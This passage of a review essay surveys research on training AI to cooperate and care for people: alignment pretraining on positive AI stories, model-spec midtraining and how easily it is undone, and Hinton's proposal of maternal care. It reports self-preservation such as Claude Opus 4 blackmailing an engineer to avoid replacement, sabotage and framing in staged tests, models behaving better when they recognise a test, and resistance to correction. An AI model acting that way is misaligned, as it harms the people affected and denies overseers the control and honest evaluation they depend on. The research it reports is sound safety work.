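- Complementary aims: the researchers estimated each player's social value orientation, from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic). In the best encounters, the two angles quickly came to add up to about 90°, as one player pressed ahead and the other gave way. The sum was lower when both raced and higher when both held back.
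- Awareness of advantage: the player with the better starting position or speed usually went first.

Yang, Liu and colleagues then wrote these principles into the prompts of five language models. Without the principles, three of the models ran a higher risk of collision than people did but did not cross first more often. Language models are too slow to play in real time, so the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had people play against these networks.

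The combined score of the agent and its human partner was nearly four times as high with the principles as with the plain prompt, and 43% higher than that of two people playing together. However, a prompt that simply put avoiding collisions first achieved most of the improvement over the plain prompt, and the principles beat it by only 12%.

Networks trained to copy people's recorded movements did worse than the agent with the principles. A network trained only on the best encounters did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, apparently because its data included no examples of players recovering from a bad start.

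The third principle also raises a question of fairness. Even when the starting conditions were equal, the vehicle went first more often, because the pedestrian had more to lose from a collision. Deferring to the player with the advantage keeps scores high, but it favours whoever can do more harm. Many traffic codes instead require vehicles to yield at pedestrian crossings. An agent that applied the same principle to negotiations would yield to powerful parties and expect weaker ones to yield to it.

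### Solomon's "happy history"

In *How To Ensure a Harmonious Future With AI*, physicist and entrepreneur Peter Solomon (2026) proposes that every AI should have the memory of a happy life, with friendships and the instincts of a mentally healthy, law-abiding person. It should also follow an agreed code of good citizenship. Breaking the code would impair its functioning, for example by dimming a robot's vision or slowing a language model's searches. Solomon presents this as a variation on Geoffrey Hinton's idea that AI should care for people as a mother does. The article is an opinion piece, the proposal is untested, and his examples are sentient robots from his own novel.

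Parts of Solomon's proposal have technical counterparts. A developer can store a biography in a database that a model consults, or fine-tune the model on it. Companies already make avatars of dead people by training models on their messages and recordings. Developers also train models on written principles, and some train them on synthetic documents about how AI systems behave. These methods don't require a sentient machine, but they also don't show that a remembered friendship would make a model treat real people well. In one of Solomon's examples, a robot programmer arrives at a company with existing friendships among the staff, who would know that the events it remembers never happened.

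The closest counterpart to the impairment is a penalty in the reward function, which changes the agent's policy during training. Slowing down a finished model teaches it nothing unless it keeps learning, and it makes the user wait. Dimming the vision of a robot that moves among people could cause accidents. The scheme also needs a reliable way to detect violations, since an agent can avoid the penalty by hiding them.

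A purely happy past might also be poor preparation. Someone who remembers only loyal friends has no example of how to deal with a cheat or repair a friendship after a quarrel. The network that copied only the best road crossings had a similar gap in its training.

### What people do and what they approve of

The main objection to all these designs is that the human record contains war, fraud and exclusion, and that people do not necessarily approve of common behaviour. For example, if seven of every ten players in recorded public goods games kept their money, an agent that learns to copy the majority will keep its own. Rare conduct, such as donating a kidney to a stranger, can also be admirable. Quixote gives more reward for events that appear in more stories, so it would undervalue such conduct even if it were praised in every story that included it.

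Software can distinguish what people do from what they should do when people state each clearly. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that records how often people do something separately from whether it is permissible. "People sometimes steal" changes the record of how common stealing is, while "You should not steal" changes the record of whether it is permissible. Both records are useful to a cooperative agent, which has to expect some theft without stealing itself.

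The system also keeps track of disagreement. Olson and Forbus give each statement a weight of 0.9 and leave 0.1 unassigned, because no source is completely reliable. If two people say you must not eat on the bus, the system's belief that eating is forbidden rises to 0.99. If one says it is forbidden and the other says it is optional, its belief in each is about 0.47.

Olson and Forbus's system read 100 sentences, half about what people do and half about what they should do, and then answered all 94 test questions correctly. But the questions covered only norms stated in those sentences, and Olson and Forbus did not test whether the norms were good. Most of the human record is also less explicit, and a chronicle of a siege, for example, may not include any judgment about whether the besiegers should have been there.

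Designers can leave out the bad parts of the record. Frazier and colleagues removed the overtly racist and misogynistic plots from *Plotto*, which reduced it from 1,462 plot ideas to 900. This assumes that whoever selects the material can already recognise good conduct, and that the agent doesn't need the discarded examples. The road-crossing experiment casts doubt on the second assumption. An agent may need to see bad conduct, along with some indication that it is bad and how people responded to it.

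Annotation keeps the bad examples and labels them, so it depends on annotators agreeing, judging soundly and answering the right question. Frazier and colleagues had five people label each plot event and told them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context. That is closer to asking how common the behaviour is than whether people approve of it. They dropped events when the labellers disagreed too much, leaving 555 of 900 from *Plotto* and 445 of 800 from science fiction. The accuracy figures therefore exclude many of the disputed cases, where an agent would most need guidance.

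ProgressGym aims to learn the direction in which values change instead of the average of past values. An agent could then learn from a century that accepted slavery without accepting slavery itself, if the trend was towards abolition. This assumes that later values are better and that trends continue. Qiu and colleagues say that they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but their Predict and Coevolve scores count closeness to the values of later centuries as progress. An agent in 1900 would score well by anticipating whatever people came to believe next, whether or not it was an improvement.

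A more defensible approach is to use history as evidence about what sustains cooperation and to judge the resulting norms separately. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) describes a project in which the psychologists Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna plan to do this. Humans are the only species that cooperates among millions of strangers, and societies have left evidence of successful and failed attempts to do so. Research on these societies suggests, for example, that cooperation is easier to sustain when defection is visible and has consequences.

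But the same sanctions can enforce food taboos, clothing customs and harmful practices. Levine and Muthukrishna therefore intend to judge the norms that agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness. These standards could come from contractualism, a family of moral theories in which right and wrong depend on what the people affected could agree to. A contractualist standard could count against a price-fixing deal that suits every seller, because the customers would not agree to it. The designers would again have to choose and defend a moral principle, but they would use it to judge norms and could still let agents learn the details from people.

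The project has not yet reported results. It plans to measure how reliably current agents reason about rules and agreements, and to use lifelike simulations to test which incentives, norms and institutions from human societies help groups of agents cooperate.

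## Training on written accounts of well-behaved AI

A language model's pretraining text includes histories and stories about how people have treated one another, but it also includes a great deal of writing about AI. Some of this is science fiction about machines that turn on their makers, news about chatbots, and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. A developer can remove examples of AI behaving badly, or add examples of it behaving well, and test whether the finished model behaves differently.

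### How a description can become a disposition

When a pretraining text introduces a speaker as an AI assistant, the model has to predict what that speaker will do next, based only on the text it has been trained on. If most of what it was trained on about AI describes systems that lie to avoid being switched off, it will assign a higher probability to a lie. Post-training then teaches the model to play one particular character, a helpful assistant. But no set of examples covers every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on what it learned to predict in pretraining.

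*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) calls the harmful version of this effect self-fulfilling misalignment. It depends on out-of-context learning, in which a model learns a statement in one setting and acts on it in another. For example, a model that has read essays about power-seeking AI might seek power while running a company's email.

An experiment with character names supports this explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional job in which it could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the story called the AI Claude than when it used another name. Post-training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character, so under another name the model relied more on what it had learned about AI systems in general.

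### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the idea by pretraining models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. There were four versions:

- Unfiltered: ordinary web text.
- Filtered: the same text without most discussion of AI or of evil non-human minds. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, and other documents from the same collection filled the gap.
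- Negative accounts: ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- Positive accounts: ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well.

Other language models wrote the roughly 15 million synthetic documents in forms such as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. In many of the positive accounts, the AI considers a harmful option and rejects it.

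The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned option always has some appeal for the AI, such as survival or more resources.

The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

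| Model | Article questions | Held-out textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Negative accounts | 51% | 40% |
| Positive accounts | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 6% on the held-out questions is better evidence than the fall to 9% on the article questions. Each article question had about 2,800 documents showing an AI making the right choice in a similar situation, so the fall to 9% could have come from learning those particular answers. That can't explain the result on the held-out questions, although they covered the same kinds of danger and used the same two-option format. The negative accounts made no difference to the held-out results, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains plenty of examples of badly behaved AI.

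Training on positive accounts also worked much better than filtering the training data. Filtering leaves almost no training text about AI in high-stakes situations, so the model learns little about either the temptation to misbehave or the reasons to resist it.

### What survives post-training, and what it costs

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preferences between answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with positive accounts chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

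The model trained with negative accounts ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model simply adopts the behavior it reads about. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier to target in post-training. But adding negative accounts late in training could make the post-trained model worse.

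Positive accounts also worked when added late in training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only in midtraining, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. In another version, they continued training a finished base model on a billion more tokens, half of them from positive accounts. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on positive accounts throughout. A developer can therefore improve the documents and try again without repeating pretraining, which took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips for each model.

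Models trained on positive accounts scored slightly lower on tests of ability. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the unfiltered model, 45% with positive accounts throughout training and 47% when they were used only late in training. Using positive accounts throughout lowered scores on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning by 11 points each, but left instruction-following unchanged. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

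These small models only chose between two written answers, without using tools or carrying out a plan. Their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that large developers now rely on. OpenAI followed up the idea in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the effects tended to disappear when models were later trained to reason, and found no clear improvement in more realistic chat and agent tests.

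### What worked for Claude

Anthropic used related methods on its own models after a well-known failure in a fictional scenario. In it, an AI agent at a company learns from emails that it will soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools and so gave the model little guidance on how to act as an agent.

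The researchers tried several sets of example answers on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the model misbehaved in three staged situations: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, in which the AI does nothing wrong | 30 million | 15% |
| The same situations, with the AI also explaining its values | 30 million | 3% |
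| A larger set with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of examples showed the right behaviour in situations very close to the test but had little effect. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped far more. The advice set contained only conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and asked for help. Although these were unlike the test, the advice set matched the larger set's results with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

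The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

Training on situations like those in a test can hide a problem by improving the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic reports a perfect score on the blackmail test for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. But it had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar situations, so the test is weaker evidence of how those two models behave elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 did.

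### Fiction, and what reinforcement learning did to the gains

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding one batch of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the other documents alone.

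Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated its thoughts. Of the approaches that have been tested, these stories are the closest to Solomon's proposal to give every AI the memory of a happy life, though they described how a character thinks and did not give the AI a past. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail was necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

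To test whether the gains would last, researchers trained four versions of a smaller Claude model. They trained one only on general example conversations, and the other three also on documents about the constitution. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Every version improved, and those that were ahead before this stage were still ahead after it.

This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly gentle because the rewards encouraged the same behavior as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the documents would protect a model whose rewards encouraged reward hacking. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so the training had not fully taught the models to answer as Claude.

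### Turning a constitution into training data

An AI constitution, or model spec, is a document that sets out how a developer wants a model to behave and often why. The 2026 revision of Claude's has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens, according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026). That is very little text by the standards of pretraining, so developers use language models to expand it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a sequence with three stages:

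1. A language model writes documents that describe the constitution's rules in many settings, and the researchers fine-tune the target model on them.
2. A model answers questions with the constitution in its instructions. The researchers keep the answers that comply and train the target model on them without those instructions, so that it learns to behave as if the constitution were there.
3. In reinforcement learning, another model judges each answer against the constitution and supplies the reward.

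Developers can also start earlier, in pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) does this with a constitution of 35 articles on subjects including relationships, wellbeing, and governance and power. In later training, the example answers cite the articles they follow.

*Constitutional adapters* includes a second set of documents to separate the effect of a constitution's values from the effect of training on a lot of careful prose. These documents are based on an invented handbook for careful work, which imitates the constitution's structure and tone but leaves out ethics, honesty, harm and dealings with other people.

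Rewards can also teach good character without such documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, a study done at OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements across dozens of tests, including in areas the training didn't cover.

### Teaching the reasons before the examples

Example answers rarely make clear the motive behind them. An agent that contributes its 10 units might care about the group, follow a rule or fear a fine. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) try to set the motive by training a model on documents about its spec before showing it any examples.

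In one experiment, two copies of a Llama model were trained on the same example answers, such as one preferring cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After training, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

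The main test put an email agent in staged situations where it might be replaced and could do harm to prevent that. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The figures are rates of misconduct.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Example answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
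| Documents about the spec, then example answers | 5% | 7% |

Training with the documents also let Qwen2.5 reach a similar result with about one fortieth as many examples. But when Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 far more examples with reasoning, the misconduct rate came close to zero with or without the documents. The documents may therefore matter less to a developer with a very large supply of good examples.

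Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing a spec. Some models trained on bare rules twisted them to justify harm, which Qwen2.5 did in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. This matters for cooperation because rules about sharing or keeping promises are easy to reinterpret when following them is against the agent's interests.

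### How little it takes to undo the training

Baines and colleagues, who work outside the large AI companies, checked these results. When they ran the misconduct test on the models that Li and colleagues had released, they got much the same rates. The cheese experiment held up less well. For each of six models and both values, they calculated

T(documents and examples) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

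where T is how strongly the model shows the value. The result is positive if documents and examples together do more than the sum of their separate effects, as they should if the documents change what the model learns from the examples. Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect.

The main experiment by Baines and colleagues is closer to a question about sharing. A model acts as a clerk who assigns trading voyages to crews. The midtraining documents describe clerks who choose crews either by an egalitarian charter or by profit. The charter gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. Further rules break ties, and price is never a factor. Suppose a crew that has sailed twice that year asks for 100 coins, and an equally qualified crew that has not sailed asks for 150. The voyage goes to the second crew under the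 charter and to the first under the profit rule.

After midtraining, the models learned the job from 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same answer. Baines and colleagues then tested them on cases where the rules disagreed. With GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit version chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Because the examples fit both rules, this difference came from the midtraining documents.

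That motive was fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite rule. The charter version then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit version chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the altered charter version's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

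The documents also did little to teach rules that the later examples never showed. In a version where the examples all followed the charter but never involved two of its seven clauses, midtraining raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The improvement was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

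Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too, even though Baines and colleagues rewarded only choices where the two rules agreed. In one Gemma model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the later training used example answers, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

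Most of these results come from single training runs in one invented setting, and large developers may have better methods. On the staged misconduct test, training on the documents also partly protected the model against examples that contradicted the spec. When 2% of examples contradicted it, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 65% if it had not. When 20% did, the model trained on the documents misbehaved as often as it had before any of this training.

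### Concern for those who cannot return it

Most of the misconduct in these tests harms an agent's employer or colleagues. Cooperation can also involve outsiders who cannot reward or punish the agent, and animals are an extreme case. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked being a helpful AI assistant with compassion for animals. The documents were written as institutional reports in which competent organisations considered animal welfare and got better results, and they contained no instructions to care about animals.

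The model scored 77% on 26 questions about animals, compared with 40% for one trained on compassionate answers to questions. The comparison is uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Another language model graded the test answers, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh have not yet checked its grades against those of human experts.

The documents didn't mention compassion for humans, but models trained on them also showed more concern for people than models trained on similar documents about urban density. This effect remained after further training and suggests that the models learned something broader than a fact about animals.

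The advantage on the animal questions did not last. After further training on 2,500 unrelated example answers, the model trained on documents scored 48% and the other 42%. After 5,000, both scored about 52%. Tice and colleagues found much more persistent effects. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain the difference, because they added their documents after the model had learned to follow instructions, whereas Tice and colleagues added theirs before.

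The result is also limited as evidence about cooperation, because the documents presented compassion as efficient and one grading criterion was whether the model suggested less harmful options that cost little extra. But in a public goods game, a player who contributes always ends up worse off than if they hadn't. A model that has learned that kindness benefits it may stop being kind in such a game.

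### Avoiding misconduct and cooperating

An agent can score perfectly on a blackmail test and still keep its 10 units in the public goods game, because keeping them breaks no rule. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it nearly always defected in CoopEval's unmodified games, where its instructions to maximise its own points encouraged defection.

Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has used their methods on every Claude model released since Opus 4.5. That includes Opus 4.6, whose copies mostly failed to reach a truce in Anthropic's program-rewriting experiment. Mythos 5 did far better in that experiment, but Anthropic changed many things between the two models, so the improvement may have had little to do with training on documents.

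The way researchers measured misconduct adds uncertainty. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story. If so, training on new stories may have changed what Claude expects of AI characters in fiction more than how it behaves at work. Anthropic also wrote the scenarios, trained the models and graded the results. Outside researchers could check the Qwen results because Li and colleagues released those models, but they would need Anthropic's help to check the experimental versions of Claude in the same way.

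Researchers could test this directly by training one model on accounts of AI systems that contribute to common projects, and another on equally careful documents about something else. Both models would then play social dilemmas with copies of themselves, strangers and known defectors, at stakes where cooperating means giving up a lot. The researchers should repeat the games after training each model to maximize its own payoff, the kind of training that made Piche and colleagues' models greedy.

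The accounts would also have to include free riders, so that the model does not learn to contribute regardless of what others do. They could show an AI that contributes first, stops when others take advantage of it, explains why, and starts again once they contribute their share.

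## Hinton's proposal that AI should care for people as a mother does

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He worries about AI systems so much more capable than people that they would need very little from us. Payments, reputation and punishment only influence an agent that needs something from others, so they would have little effect on such systems. Hinton proposes that developers make these systems care about people as a mother cares about her baby.

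### The argument

Hinton presented the idea in August 2025 at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. His argument runs as follows:

1. Capable agents will acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, whatever goals people give them.
2. People will not be able to dominate systems far more intelligent than they are.
3. The only familiar case of a less intelligent being steering a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.
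4. Developers should therefore make AI care about people more than about itself.

Almost any task leads to these subgoals, because an agent can't finish its work if someone switches it off, and extra money, computing time or access usually helps. Greater intelligence might prevent some disasters. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example that Hinton gave *The Atlantic*. A moderately intelligent agent told to reduce carbon dioxide decides to get rid of people, while a really smart one realises that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But the smart agent would still have reasons to protect itself and gain control.

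For the second premise, Hinton predicts that AI could control people as easily as an adult controls a three-year-old (Shibu, 2025). He therefore expects attempts to keep AI submissive to fail.

Hinton supports the third premise with the example of "a mother being controlled by her baby" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). A crying baby can get its mother out of bed because evolution gave her instincts that make her respond.

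"Controlled" overstates the baby's influence. A baby can get its mother to feed it at night, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. If the analogy holds, people would be safe and well looked after without being in charge. The first premise also applies to a caring agent, because it can't look after anyone once it is switched off and can look after people better with more resources. Hinton seems to accept this, as he told *The Atlantic* that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done.

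### What Hinton has said since, and what he concedes

At Ai4, Hinton said that he didn't know how to carry out his proposal technically, according to Playtech.ro's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că relația omenirii cu AI-ul superinteligent va semăna*, a Romanian report based on CNN's coverage. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes a November 2025 exchange in which an interviewer asked him whether work on the proposal had begun. He answered, "Not really," and added that the proposal was the only way he could see for people to coexist with superintelligent AI that has its own intentions.

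At a Toronto conference in 2026, Hinton called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. He also proposed that the caring systems protect people from rogue AIs. To do that, they would have to be at least as capable as the rogue systems, so people would depend on them even more.

In September 2026 Hinton told *The Atlantic* that current systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them, not with people's well-being. A month later, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he told *The Telegraph* that "we should make them so they really care about us". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) relays the interview and notes that the proposal remains theoretical. He repeated the comparison with a mother in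 his festival talk on 20 October and again in Vienna. TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) had announced his lecture there for 23 October.

Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, reports that Hinton also spoke at Starmus of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests. An AI system that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards, which makes it hard to check whether any method works. Developers could train a system to care, see it pass every test and still not know whether it would put people first.

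### Would a caring system keep its care?

A superintelligent system might be able to rewrite its own code, including whatever makes it care for people, but Hinton argues that it wouldn't want to remove that care. A mother may want to sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

This argument assumes that an agent judges a change to itself by the goals it has now. Suppose it counts each unit of people's welfare as w units of its own, as in the first section. Removing its care would gain it g units and cost people L units, so it keeps the care if

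w × L > g.

Suppose an agent would gain g = 10 by removing its care for people, the harm to them would be L = 4, and the agent multiplies that harm by a weight w. With a w of 1, it removes its care because the gain of 10 exceeds the harm of 4. With a w of 3, it counts the harm as 12 and keeps its care. An agent that cares about people more than itself has a w above 1, but here w must be above 2.5. If the possible gain can grow without limit while the harm stays the same, no fixed w is enough. For example, a gain of 20 would outweigh the harm even with a w of 3.

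Balogh therefore reads Hinton's requirement more strictly, to mean that no gain to the machine can justify crossing the boundary of care. Balogh has built a small simulated world on this principle, but has not shown in general that a system would choose to keep the mechanism.

The argument also covers only the deliberate removal of care, but care might disappear as an unintended effect of later training. The model that Baines and colleagues trained to assign voyages fairly mostly stopped doing so after a small change to its later training examples. Hinton claimed at Ai4 only that "most" caring systems would want to keep the instinct, so people would have to rely on those systems to deal with the exceptions.

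If the argument succeeds, it also means that mistakes in training could be harder to correct. A system accidentally trained to value people's safety far above their freedom would judge any proposed correction by that standard and have a reason to resist it. Developers would have to get the care right the first time, or make willingness to accept correction part of it.

### Does care depend on biology?

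The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. As Boran (2026) summarises his view in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, machines could at best simulate caring, and simulated caring offers no guarantee once incentives change. According to the opinion platform illuminem, hormones such as oestrogen, progesterone, prolactin and oxytocin help turn adults who avoid infants into adults who find them irresistible.

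The best reply is that a system that reliably puts people first protects them whether or not it has hormones or feels anything. Balogh takes this view, describing the care in his simulation as learned and resembling an instinct only in how it functions. Hinton goes further, and has told *The Telegraph* that AI is already conscious. Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* the same week that existing systems are not, but Hinton's proposal doesn't depend on who is right.

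Thagard's point about incentives is harder to answer. A tired mother usually still gets up for her baby, but the language models that Piche and colleagues trained on their own payoffs all became greedy. Biology doesn't guarantee care either, since some parents neglect their children. But researchers can test how well a trained disposition to care holds up when caring requires sacrifice, and Thagard's objection is a good reason to do so before relying on that disposition.

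### LeCun's fixed objectives

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing "a simplified version" of his own idea, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. LeCun's idea, which he calls objective-driven AI, is to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete objectives people give them, within guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives subservience to humans and empathy as examples of guardrails, along with many simple rules such as not running people over. LeCun compares these built-in objectives to the instincts and drives of animals.

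Guardrails are attractive because a designer could inspect them and no later reward could outweigh them. It would also matter less whether the system wanted to keep caring for people, as long as it could not alter its own architecture. But Hinton doubts that such restrictions would hold, because he expects a much smarter system to find ways around them.

Empathy is also much harder to specify than a rule about knives. A designer would need a measure of how other people are doing and a way for the system to estimate it. These are much of what Hinton's proposal lacks. The guardrails can also conflict. If a user orders an agent to trick an elderly relative out of her savings, obeying would satisfy the subservience guardrail but violate the empathy one, so someone has to decide which comes first. LeCun's plan also requires a different kind of machine from a language model, because language models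 learn their dispositions in training and have no separate place for a fixed objective. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he bases the plan on a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture.

LeCun has also offered a counterexample to the claim that mothers and babies are the only model. In a post quoted by Harrison Dupré in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, LeCun wrote that political, business and military leaders direct staff who are often smarter than they are. Hinton could answer that those staff are only somewhat smarter, need their salaries and can lose their jobs. He sums up his own proposal by saying that you can fire an assistant but you can't fire your mother. Still, the example weakens his third premise by showing that institutions can also put less able people in charge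 of more able ones, though nobody knows how large a gap in ability they can handle.

### Why a mother?

Boran calls the proposal sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. She also doubts the idea of a maternal instinct, a question Harrison Dupré raises too in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*. Boran's larger complaint is that talk of selfless machines distracts from holding the small, privileged group that builds these systems accountable.

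Hinton's argument can use caregivers in general as its example, rather than only mothers. In a column for the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested looking to caregivers, including parents, grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers, for an answer to the problem of aligning AI. With this wider group, the third premise no longer depends on a special female instinct. If people largely learn to care, Hinton's example gives less assurance that care is automatic and permanent, but it gives developers more reason to hope that training can produce it.

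Changing the word doesn't remove the self-sacrifice. If Hinton is right that AI systems have experiences, making them care more about us than about themselves needs a moral defence. Governance and care are compatible, and Hinton presses legislators for independent testing of AI models.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejects the comparison of people to infants and wants human-centred AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, a former interim head of OpenAI, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI. Their alternatives are more appealing than infancy, but leave open what would keep a vastly more capable system in such a relationship. The disagreement depends partly on whether anyone has to build that system. Hinton has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but he expects it to be developed anyway because AI is so useful.

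### Care that makes people passive

Too much care could also do harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "enfeeblement" to describe the danger that people will hand so much work to machines that they lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilisation. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks the greater loss would be people's capacity to care about anything, which they would lose if they stopped using it.

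Fiction explored machines that care for people long before AI existed. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) discusses E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a Machine feeds, houses and medicates people who live alone in small rooms. It also destroys infants who show too much physical strength, because they would be unhappy in such a life. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt", an automated house ties the children's shoes and paints their pictures. When their father plans to switch it off for a while, his son asks what else there is to do but look, listen and smell.

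Christian answers that neither machine really cares for people, and that good care accepts people as they are and helps them look after one another and, where possible, stop needing care. Gopnik's research suggests something similar. In Rousse's account of it, a good caregiver supports another person's developing autonomy instead of working towards a fixed outcome. One of Hinton's slides in Toronto came close to this view by describing AI that wants people to "realize their full but rather limited potential".

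A parent can give a child more and more freedom because the child eventually becomes as capable as the parent, but Hinton expects AI to remain far more capable than people. Care for the very old may be a better comparison, though Christian accepts that its aim can't be quite the same as that of raising a child. People could still become more capable than they were and keep making their own decisions. But they could do so only as long as the AI system allowed it, so its care would have to include respect for their choices from the start.

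### What a caregiving objective would have to specify

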